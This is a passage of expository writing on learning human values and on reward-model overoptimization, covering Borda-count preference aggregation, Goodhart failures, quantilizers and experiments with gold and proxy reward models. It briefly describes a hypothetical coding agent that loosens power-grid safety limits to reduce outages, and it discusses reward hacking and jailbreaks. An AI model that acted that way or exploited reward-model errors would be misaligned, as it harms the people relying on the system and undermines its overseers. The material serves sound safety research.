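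He gives a formula for using these connections. The total value V of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the other outcomes x that it affects,

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact is how much o changes the expected value of x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose the old woman gives having flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0, and she thinks a vaccination would cut her chance of flu from 15 to 5 percent. The impact is

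(−100 × 0.05) − (−100 × 0.15) = 10.

If she gives a sore arm a value of −2, the vaccination is worth 8 to her overall. A system that stored only the final 8 would record that she wanted a vaccination but not why, and it would have no basis for telling her about a pill that worked better.

In this account, a robot can predict many of people's preferences from a few basic facts about what they care about and a lot of commonsense knowledge about things like scorpions and flu. This strengthens the inference from commonsense to values, especially for unprecedented disasters. Spotify can predict what music you will like from data on other people's listening. No such data can exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, but a machine could still infer that people would hate it.

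The formula helps less when two things a person cares about conflict. The robot can predict that the old woman wants to avoid burns and to run her own kitchen, but her choice about a new gas stove depends on how much weight she gives to each. It also depends on her beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because he thinks it does almost no harm, and asks whether an AI should help him get cigarettes. The formula can give both the value the man puts on smoking now and the value he would put on it if he knew the risks. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two the AI should act on.

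### One score for raters who disagree

Ratings raise a further problem, because a reward model is usually trained on ratings from many people without data on who they are. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's data, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they were following.

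They proved that fitting one score to such ratings amounts to holding an election under a rule called the Borda count. For each option, take the share of raters who prefer it to each of the others and add up the shares. The option with the highest total gets the highest score. Suppose raters compare three plans for dinner:

- A: the old woman cooks alone.
- B: she cooks while the robot lifts the hot pans.
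- C: the robot cooks.

Sixty percent of raters care most about her independence and rank the plans A, B, C. The other 40 percent care most about safety and rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Plan B wins, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. The standard formula for reward models, fitted to these numbers, scores B about 0.3 points above A. It therefore predicts that about 58 percent of raters prefer B, when only 40 percent do.

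Plan A also beats C, so it is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option among the known defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count. But choosing B isn't obviously a mistake, because it is nobody's last choice and a family might well settle on it as a compromise.

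The result's dependence on plan C, which everyone thinks is worse than B, is harder to defend. If the developers had asked only about A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Raters can also exploit this dependence. If the 60 percent pretended to rank the plans A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and they would get their first choice.

The score also leaves out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. Suppose reading about it lowers welfare by 1 point for each of the 80 percent who are well off and raises it by 20 points for each of the other 20 percent. Average welfare then rises by 3.2 points. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, it would fall by 0.4. In both cases 80 percent of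 users prefer an answer that leaves the grant out, so the ratings are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average welfare from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

They also found conditions in which a single score works well. If the hidden differences are like random noise that affects every option in the same way, the score ranks the options by their average value. A crowd of slightly careless raters is therefore much less of a problem than two groups with settled, opposing views.

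Developers can sometimes detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and trained a reward model without labels to distinguish the two kinds of ratings. They tested it on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained only on the ratings for harmlessness. They then trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. The ranges were wider when the two kinds of ratings were mixed, and judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the figure to 13.4 percent in the best case. A range of scores can show developers that their raters disagree, but developers still have to decide how to handle the disagreement.

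The Borda proof does not depend on the ratings being about values. If raters disagreed about which of three times is right for boiling an egg, the reward model would combine their answers by the same rule and might favour the wrong time, but the developers could check its answer by boiling eggs for each of the three times.

### How much the proofs rule out

These results differ in how much they prove and in which values they concern.

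| Result | What is proved | Main assumptions | Values affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reward can explain any behaviour | An impossibility: behaviour alone can't identify the reward | People may pursue their wants in any way at all, however strange | Reflective |
| Simplicity doesn't select the sensible explanation | Absurd explanations are nearly as short as any; that the sensible one is longer is a conjecture | A "reasonable" programming language | Reflective |
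| One score fitted to mixed ratings follows the Borda count | What the standard method does, with no claim that other methods must do the same | Unlimited ratings, every pair equally likely to come up, and no limits on the scores | Stated |
| Comparisons can't in general reveal average welfare | An impossibility for every method that uses only such comparisons | Raters are anonymous, and one person's gains can be measured against another's | Both |

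The Borda proof is also limited to a fixed list of options, while a chatbot can write endlessly many answers, and developers often collect new ratings as the chatbot changes.

The theorem about behaviour and rewards assumes that a machine can predict everything a person does and says, so it doesn't rule out predicting stated values. Those predictions include what the old woman would say about cooking after a month of reading about burns, which sounds much like a reflective value. They also include what she would say after a month of flattery from a robot trying to make her depend on it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a machine has changed someone's behaviour, you can describe the person as sensibly pursuing new wants or as still having old wants that the machine has overridden. Both descriptions fit everything the old woman does, so the robot would need some other reason to trust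 her answer after the reading more than her answer after the flattery.

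## What theory says about approximate objectives and approximate world models

No robot will understand the old woman's values or her kitchen perfectly. People who doubt the inference from commonsense to values often think that optimization pressure makes errors about values much more dangerous than errors about the kitchen. They expect roughly right beliefs about stoves and floors to produce roughly right behavior, but they think a robot that searches hard enough for the highest score on a roughly right objective may do something terrible. Mathematical models support this claim only under certain conditions.

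### Choosing the best of a thousand plans

Suppose the robot considers 1,000 plans for the old woman's day. Each plan has a true value V, but the robot's estimate includes an error E, so it sees only the proxy

U = V + E.

Let each plan's true value V and error E be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is then a rather poor proxy for true value, because half of the variation in scores is error. The highest of the 1,000 scores is about 4.58 on average. True value and error contribute equally to high scores, so the winning plan's expected true value is half that, about 2.29.

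The robot overestimates the value of the plan it picks by a factor of two, but the plan is still very good. A random plan would be worth 0 on average, and a robot that could see true values would get about 3.24. Searching more plans also helps, raising the expected true value of the plan it picks from about 1.09 with ten plans to 3.44 with a million.

So an approximate objective doesn't have to fail under optimization. But in experiments with real reward models, true quality can fall as the proxy score rises, which means that at least one assumption in this example is too favorable.

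### When huge errors are not rare enough

One favorable assumption is that huge errors almost never happen. The normal distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly. Suppose instead that the errors have a heavy tail, and the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. An error above 30 then occurs about once in 900 plans, whereas a true value above 5 still occurs only about once in 3.5 million. The plan with the highest score nearly always ranks first because of a huge error. Its expected true value is only about 0.08 if the robot searches 1,000 plans and about 0.003 if it searches a million, so searching more plans brings the expected result closer to that of choosing at random.

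*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens whenever the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper also proves that true value keeps growing as the system selects for higher scores if the error is independent of true value and has light enough tails, and true value has no upper limit.

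Developers usually try to contain such errors by penalizing a language model for moving away from the model they started with. They measure the distance by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the new model's probability, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the original would rarely give. Training aims to maximise the average reward minus a multiple of the divergence.

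With heavy tails, a model can raise its average score a lot while incurring little of this penalty. Suppose the scores of the original model's answers follow the 1/x² rule, so that it gives an answer scoring over 10,000 once in 100 million tries. If the new model gives such answers once in 1,000 tries, its average score rises by about 20. The divergence is only about 0.01, because the model behaves as before 99.9 percent of the time. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 20 would require a divergence of at least 200.

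Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring text in 1 percent of its answers would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. So these reward models don't seem vulnerable to this particular exploit. They may still be unsafe, because the encouraging theorems also require errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on rambling answers.

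"Catastrophic" is also a strong word for this result, since the new model just ends up no better than the original. The training would be wasted, but the old woman would be no worse off than with her previous robot.

### What an objective leaves out

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe using two reference points. One is the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent. The other is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences, which is typically far lower because people have already changed the world to suit themselves. An agent's performance is catastrophic when it undoes the benefits of those changes. On a small scale, the old woman may have spent years arranging her kitchen so that she can reach everything sitting down, and a robot could ruin this in an afternoon by rearranging the shelves to speed up its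 own cooking.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how an objective can cause such losses by leaving things out. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the objective includes only some of them. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four amounts, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective because the other two are harder to measure.

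Suppose every amount starts at 4 and none can fall below 0. This table follows the system as it optimizes.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5.8 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| Highest possible score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system can raise its score by using idle resources, which also raises true utility. After that, it can raise its score only by taking resources from diversity and well-being, so true utility eventually falls below its starting point while the score keeps rising.

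In this example, the loss stops when the neglected attributes reach 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can also be unlimited. If a neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective will eventually push utility below any given level. The main condition is that ever-larger gains in some attributes can't make up for ever-larger losses in others. This seems true of many human values, since no amount of good cooking would make up for losing all human company.

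The theorem covers objectives that ignore something completely, but a reward model trained on many human judgements is more likely to give it too little weight. This can make a large difference to the outcome. If the recommender's objective gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the highest-scoring state would have a true utility of about 19.0 out of a possible 20. At a tenth of their proper weight, it would be about 15.5.

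Giving something weight in an objective doesn't always protect it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant with an objective that increases with both the number of meals and the satisfaction of customers. If the restaurant can serve many more meals by neglecting its customers, it may still maximize the objective by sacrificing their satisfaction completely. The paper proves that catastrophes are possible under a wide range of conditions, but it doesn't give their probability, which would require knowing which wrong objectives training tends to produce.

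### How much developers would have to specify

Developers might avoid these problems by telling the machine more about what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a minimum amount of information that they would have to supply for an objective to be safe, but doesn't show that this amount would be enough. The calculation applies to objectives that judge only outcomes, and to an agent so capable that it knows how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected score.

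In their model, a wrong objective is dangerous when the agent is competent. A robot with random control signals will fall over and lie on the floor, where it can do little harm, but an extremely capable robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something no human would recognize. They also imagine a coding agent that manages software for a power grid and whose objective is to keep the number of outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. Developers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but they can't list every such trick in advance.

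The lower limit on the information is

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(s‖m).

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The lowest value that counts as safe is s, and m is slightly above the expected value of maximizing an objective unrelated to human preferences. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins that land heads with probabilities s and m. An outcome in this model is a complete course of events, so a is tiny. Describing one safe future wouldn't help much, because the agent probably couldn't bring about that exact one, so developers would need a long list of alternatives.

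If s is 0.5 and m is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is also one in a billion, the developers must supply at least 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, far less than the text that developers use to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities, so whether developers could meet the requirement is a matter of judgement.

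The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. Such a robot could learn that it is bad to lock the old woman in on Monday without learning that it is also bad on Tuesday. Real models generalize far better. A version of Delphi trained on only a thousandth of the full set of 1.7 million judgements still agreed with people on most new cases. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups, and the agent generalizes perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the requirement could remain enormous if each group is about as hard to reach as a single outcome. How well a learner generalizes to futures unlike any that people have judged is still an open question.

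Their last theorem is more hopeful. For any amount of information, however small, there is some objective and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than it would with no information. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It fits the recommender, which did good until it had used up the spare resources. However, the theorem doesn't specify where developers should stop optimizing.

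### How a small average error can hide a huge one

If every score the robot gives is within 0.1 of the plan's true value, the plan it scores highest is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. In the worst case, it scores the plan it chooses 0.1 too high and the best plan 0.1 too low. This limit holds however many plans it searches, so an objective that is approximately right about every option is safe to maximize.

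Developers can't check every option, so they measure the average error on a set of examples. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied when a low average error guarantees low regret, the shortfall from the best available course of action. They scale regret from 0 for the best possible behaviour to 1 for the worst. They prove that regret stays below L if

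ε < k × d × L / √2,

where ε is the reward model's average error as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and d is the probability of the rarest case in the training data. The factor k depends on the task and is at most 1.

Suppose k is 1, the rarest case makes up one millionth of the data, and the developers will accept a regret of 0.1. The guarantee then requires an average error below 0.00000007. A reward model with an average error of 0.001 would look very accurate in testing, but its error would be about 14,000 times this limit. A better proof couldn't raise the limit in general by more than a factor of √2.

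The limit is so strict because a reward model could be right about everything except the rarest case, completely wrong there, and still have an average error of only one in a million. A system that searches for the highest score could then choose that case every time. For a chatbot, the rare case might be a harmful answer in an odd style, such as Lukas Fluri's example of bomb-building instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data would contain almost no such answers, so a reward model could score them highly without noticeably raising its average error.

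More varied data may not solve this. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies, no two of which lead to any of the same cases, no set of training data is safe. With a permitted average error of 0.01, a hundred such policies are enough, because at least one of them must lead to cases that make up no more than 1 percent of the data. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting point.

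These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues count a set of data as unsafe if even one bad reward model could fit it well, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce that model. Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than the worst case. A network that has learned to give low scores to bomb instructions in fifty languages may well do the same for bomb instructions written in emoji. He suggests the results may explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers it was supposed to refuse, but he doesn't say how many real failures they explain.

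A reward model's mistake about a rare case also matters more if the system can bring that case about. If the model misjudges what a robot should do in a gas leak, and the robot can't cause leaks, the mistake matters only on the rare occasions when one happens. But a chatbot can use an emoji-filled style in answer to any request, so a mistake about that style can affect every answer.

### Errors about the world can cost more

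World models have the same problem with averages, and small errors in them can do more damage. The simulation lemma, a standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning, shows how much. Suppose the robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and multiplies the weight it gives to rewards by γ for each further step into the future. Its estimate of any reward is wrong by at most r, and its estimate of the probability of anything that could happen next is wrong by at most t. Then its estimate of a policy's total value is wrong by at most

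r/(1 − γ) + γt/(1 − γ)².

With γ at 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. If r and t are both 0.001, errors about rewards can change the estimate by at most 0.1, while errors about what happens next can change it by as much as 9.9. If the robot chooses the policy that looks best, it can lose up to twice these amounts. A mistake about a reward affects the total once each time it occurs, but a mistake about what happens next can also affect every later step, as when the robot overlooks a one-in-a-thousand chance that the old woman will slip and break her hip.

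The comparison is rough, because these are upper limits and an error in a probability differs in kind from an error in a reward. But it does suggest that slightly wrong beliefs can be dangerous, as slightly wrong values can. Optimization pressure makes both worse. The error E in the example of the thousand plans could also have come from bad predictions, and the robot would then tend to choose plans whose success it had overestimated.

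The difference appears when the robot carries out the plan it ranks highest. If E came from bad predictions, the robot expected 4.58 and on average gets 2.29, so it has evidence that its world model is wrong somewhere. If E came from a bad objective, the day goes as predicted, and the robot, judging it by that same objective, scores it at the expected 4.58. Only someone with another way of judging the day could discover that it was worth 2.29.

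Suppose the robot overestimates the friction of the kitchen tiles, assuming a coefficient of 0.6. Moving at one metre per second, it expects to stop within about 8.5 centimetres. But the tiles are wet and the true coefficient is 0.3, so it rolls for 17 centimetres and hits the table. It can calculate the correct coefficient from that distance, on the same floor where it needs the answer. It also has a reason to do so whatever its goal, since collisions interfere with most goals.

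Now suppose the robot gives the old woman's wishes half the weight they deserve. Its developers estimated this weight from nurses' ratings in a clinic, and the robot gets no new measurement of it in her kitchen. The robot cooks dinner itself and, as it predicted, she doesn't get burned but does complain. As in the earlier argument about self-correction, its present objective gives it no reason to raise the weight.

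There are exceptions on both sides of this contrast. The robot can learn about friction by bumping into a table, but if it is wrong about how quickly leaking gas fills a room, it may not get a chance to correct the mistake. And developers could design it to treat its objective as uncertain and her complaints as evidence about the right weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating an incomplete objective can produce gains where a fixed one would eventually cause losses, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning what people want. A robot designed this way would have a reason to find errors in the weight, but it would still depend on her to complain and on its developers to have told it what complaints mean.

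### Drawing a face and maximizing a face

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that learned values would contain errors bad enough to matter. She is responding to Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, meaning that losing a single part of it could ruin everything. For example, a machine with all our values except a dislike of boredom might make people relive one perfect moment forever.

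Grace replies that one could call human faces fragile for the same reason, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't leave out noses. Almost all the faces she saw on a website of generated portraits looked normal, though one was made of neon green goo. People who draw a face or write down their values from memory leave out whole parts, while a system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes. She thinks that if AI learns her values as well as it has learned faces, it may carry them out better than she does.

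This is a good answer to the example of boredom, but a program that generates faces is sampling. It produces typical faces, so if 1 percent of what it has learned is wrong, about 1 percent of its pictures will be wrong. Suppose you instead searched all possible images for the one that a program scored as most like a face. The search would find images that the program wrongly scored high as well as faces, and the highest-scoring image might not look like a face at all. Researchers have found images that look like static to people but that image classifiers label with near certainty.

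Grace's objection partly survives this distinction, because a machine may not need to search in this way. People don't choose friends by looking for whoever most strongly triggers their sense of friendliness, and if they did, they might end up with con artists. Her objection is strong for a robot that has learned what good carers typically do and does that, since it is more like the portrait program. It is much weaker for a robot that generates a million plans and carries out the one that its model of her values scores highest, which is more like the search for the perfect face.

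Developers can also choose something in between. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a *quantilizer*, which starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what experienced carers do. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If ordinary carers cause some harm with probability h, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most

h/q.

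Suppose a randomly chosen action by a carer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious burn. A robot that picks at random from the top 1 percent of such actions has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, whatever is wrong with its objective. The KL divergence of its choices from the carers' is ln(100), or about 4.6. This method limits how much harm a mistaken score can do, but it also gives up some value. In the example with normal distributions, picking from the top 1 percent of plans gives an expected true value of about 1.88, compared with 2.29 for taking the best of a thousand.

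The limit depends on how well the carers act. If they often do something harmful, such as talking over the patient, a quantilizer whose proxy rewards speed might do it nearly every time. The risks also accumulate over many decisions. And a quantilizer will never find a treatment that no carer would have thought of, though the hope of such discoveries is a large part of why people want very capable machines.

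### How far the fragility of value reaches

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith looks for a general argument that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to worthless results. The best one he finds is roughly that two sets of values may agree well on familiar options but disagree in the much larger space that a very powerful system searches. If they do disagree there, you can't infer how good an outcome is by the right values from the fact that it is the best by the wrong ones. You should then expect the outcome to be only as good as a random point in the space. He doesn't consider the argument conclusive, since it doesn't explain when the two sets of values should start to disagree.

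Kwa and colleagues' theorem describes one way that optimizing an approximate objective could fail, with true value falling back to the average of the options. How bad that is depends on the options. An average answer from a decent chatbot is still decent, but an average pick from all the possible arrangements of the matter in a galaxy is presumably worthless to people. Much of the fear about fragile values therefore comes from the size of the space that a future system might search.

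Carlsmith also points out that the argument isn't specific to machines. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would have lost almost everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If any difference in values is enough for disaster, people should fear one another's ideal futures almost as much as a machine's, and someone whose values shifted slightly after reading a book should fear the future they would now choose.

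Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create futures far better than a worthless one. If he is right, either some differences in values are survivable even under strong optimization, or people's values would converge on reflection. Grace similarly argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point, and that letting a machine with values in that region decide might be no worse than letting another person decide. She concludes that the question is one of degree, because nobody knows how close is close enough.

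A slightly misaligned machine might also differ from us in a way that hardly matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. This system is misaligned under a strict definition, but arguments that misalignment leads to catastrophe need machines whose goals are much more seriously wrong.

Values can also be satiable, meaning that a modest amount of something is enough. Carlsmith mentions that satiable values might limit conflict between people who mostly want good lives for themselves and their families, and asks whether developers could give machines such values. A robot whose objective is a good enough dinner has little reason to search a million plans for a better one. But a robot whose objective is to be as certain as possible that the dinner was good enough can always find something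 else to check.

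## What experiments show when learned rewards and world models are pushed hard

To test whether a learned objective fails under strong optimization, researchers have to compare the scores it gives answers with how good those answers really are as optimization increases. Human judgements would be the obvious measure of quality, but the experiments need so many that researchers usually use a model to rate the answers instead.

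In the standard design, a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters, and its scores count as the truth. Researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. Then they optimize a language model's answers against the proxy and score them with the gold model. It is as if an experienced nurse defined good care, a trainee learned from her verdicts, and the home-care robot learned only from the trainee.

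Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher on the proxy.

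Both methods gave the same general picture. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. The falling stage is overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one, the gain in gold score roughly follows these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The two methods have different values of α and β. In both, α measures how quickly true quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization undoes the improvement. According to Gao and colleagues, random noise in the proxy lowers α by wasting some of the optimization pressure, while β comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

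The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak gain is 1.25, at d = 2.5. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak means choosing among about 1,400 answers, and losing the whole gain means choosing among about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, the peak, found the same way, is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

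Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data generally helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one. This is mildly reassuring, because you might expect a more capable system to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. But they compared only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for a system that can deliberately manipulate its evaluator.

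### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

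√min(ln M, K).

Their argument treats the gold scores of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of these are possible replies to the request at hand, the data say something about roughly 2pM useful answers. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 ln n) above average, and no system can do better than find it. The budget K sets a separate limit, because it allows about as much selection as taking the best of e^K answers. Together the two limits give

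gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same form, up to a constant factor.

The budget that the data can support is therefore about ln(pM). When M is large, the leading term is ln M, and since

2 ln M = ln(M²),

doubling the usable budget requires squaring the data. If you ignore p, a thousand comparisons support a budget of about 6.9, and doubling it to 13.8 takes a million. The achievable gain then grows only by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. (More exactly, developers have to square the number of relevant comparisons, pM.)

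This is less of a problem for best-of-n, because its divergence is close to ln n − 1, so developers would also have to square the number of answers to use up the doubled divergence budget. Reinforcement learning can increase divergence much faster. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a divergence penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so training for twice as long would quadruple it. They caution that a given divergence doesn't mean the same thing under both methods, but training for another week is clearly easier than squaring an already large number of human judgements.

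To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 real requests to chatbots and had a language model write 600 responses to each. A gold model with 70 billion parameters made up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data, then tested each proxy on 128 other requests, with 8,192 responses for each request.

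With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain achieved, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. But plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, which is too close to tell whether the square root is needed. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better than ln M by a small but statistically significant margin. When the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, √(ln M) still fitted well, although ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

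The data ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000. Since 600 squared is 360,000, the whole experiment covers only about one doubling of the usable budget, and extrapolating much further would be risky. Aouad and colleagues also increased the data by adding requests, so variety grew along with quantity. They located each proxy's peak using the gold scores, which developers working with real people don't have. Those developers could know how much gain their data allows and still stop optimizing at the wrong point.

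### Asking several judges

One remedy is to use several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates an answer, the others won't. Thomas Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested cautious ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest score that any model gave. In their gold-model experiments, this practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection and improved the final gold score by up to 70 percent.

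How well this works depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze the average of J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of the averaged error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Five judges with unrelated errors reduce the variance to a fifth. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 0.6 of its original size, and no number of judges can reduce it below half. A hundred of them are then worth about two independent judges. Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected loss from picking the top-scoring answer out of n is at most

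2√(2v ln n),

where v is the variance of the averaged error if the errors are normally distributed. Five unrelated judges cut this limit by 55 percent, but five correlated ones cut it by only 23 percent.

Reward models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which disagreement among them can't reveal. Suppose every model gives a robot one point too many for being cheerful. The scores would be the same if cheerfulness deserved the extra point. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so they need some outside measure of quality.

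An outside measure that developers use to check the judges will contain errors too, and in the comparison those errors look like a mistake that all the judges share. Two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, because then only the judges' mistakes appear in both comparisons. For a maths answer, developers might use a program that checks the result and a judge built in a different way. It is harder to think of two such measures for how much an old woman's independence is worth.

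### Avoiding unusual answers

Another approach is to distrust high scores for answers unlike those the reward model knows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small extra network to predict how the reward model represents ordinary answers internally. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract its prediction error u from the score r:

cautious score = r − λu,

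where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained this network only on answers to school maths problems, then tested it on those and on two other sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n, followed by the percentage when n was 512.

| How the system picks an answer | School maths | Harder maths | Varied reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
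| Highest reward-model score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Highest cautious score | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Most typical answer, ignoring the reward model | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On school maths, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.7 points to 1.5. On the varied tasks it recovered much of the loss, but the system did twice as well at n = 512 when it didn't use the reward model at all. So part of the benefit came from avoiding odd answers, which also means giving up some good ones, as a quantilizer does.

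Yu and colleagues didn't need a gold model, because a maths answer is either right or wrong. When they optimised against their uncorrected reward model, accuracy still showed the usual rise and then fall. So a learned judge of maths can also fail when optimised hard, though developers can detect the failure by checking the answers.

### Asking for new ratings

Optimization tends to lead a system to answers that the proxy has never seen, so developers can collect judgements of those answers and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate how much this would help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same throughout, the gain is

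k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

New ratings therefore add βd ln k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. More rounds do not remove the waste that lowers α.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model compared new answers written in response to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized a small language model against it. After one round, heavy optimization pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even under heavy optimization. Most versions of the method improved little after the third round, however, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

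Training each proxy on the ratings from every round so far gave the best results, partly because it provided more data. But proxies trained only on the latest ratings, with no increase in data, also did much better than the first proxy. So ratings of the system's current answers do help.

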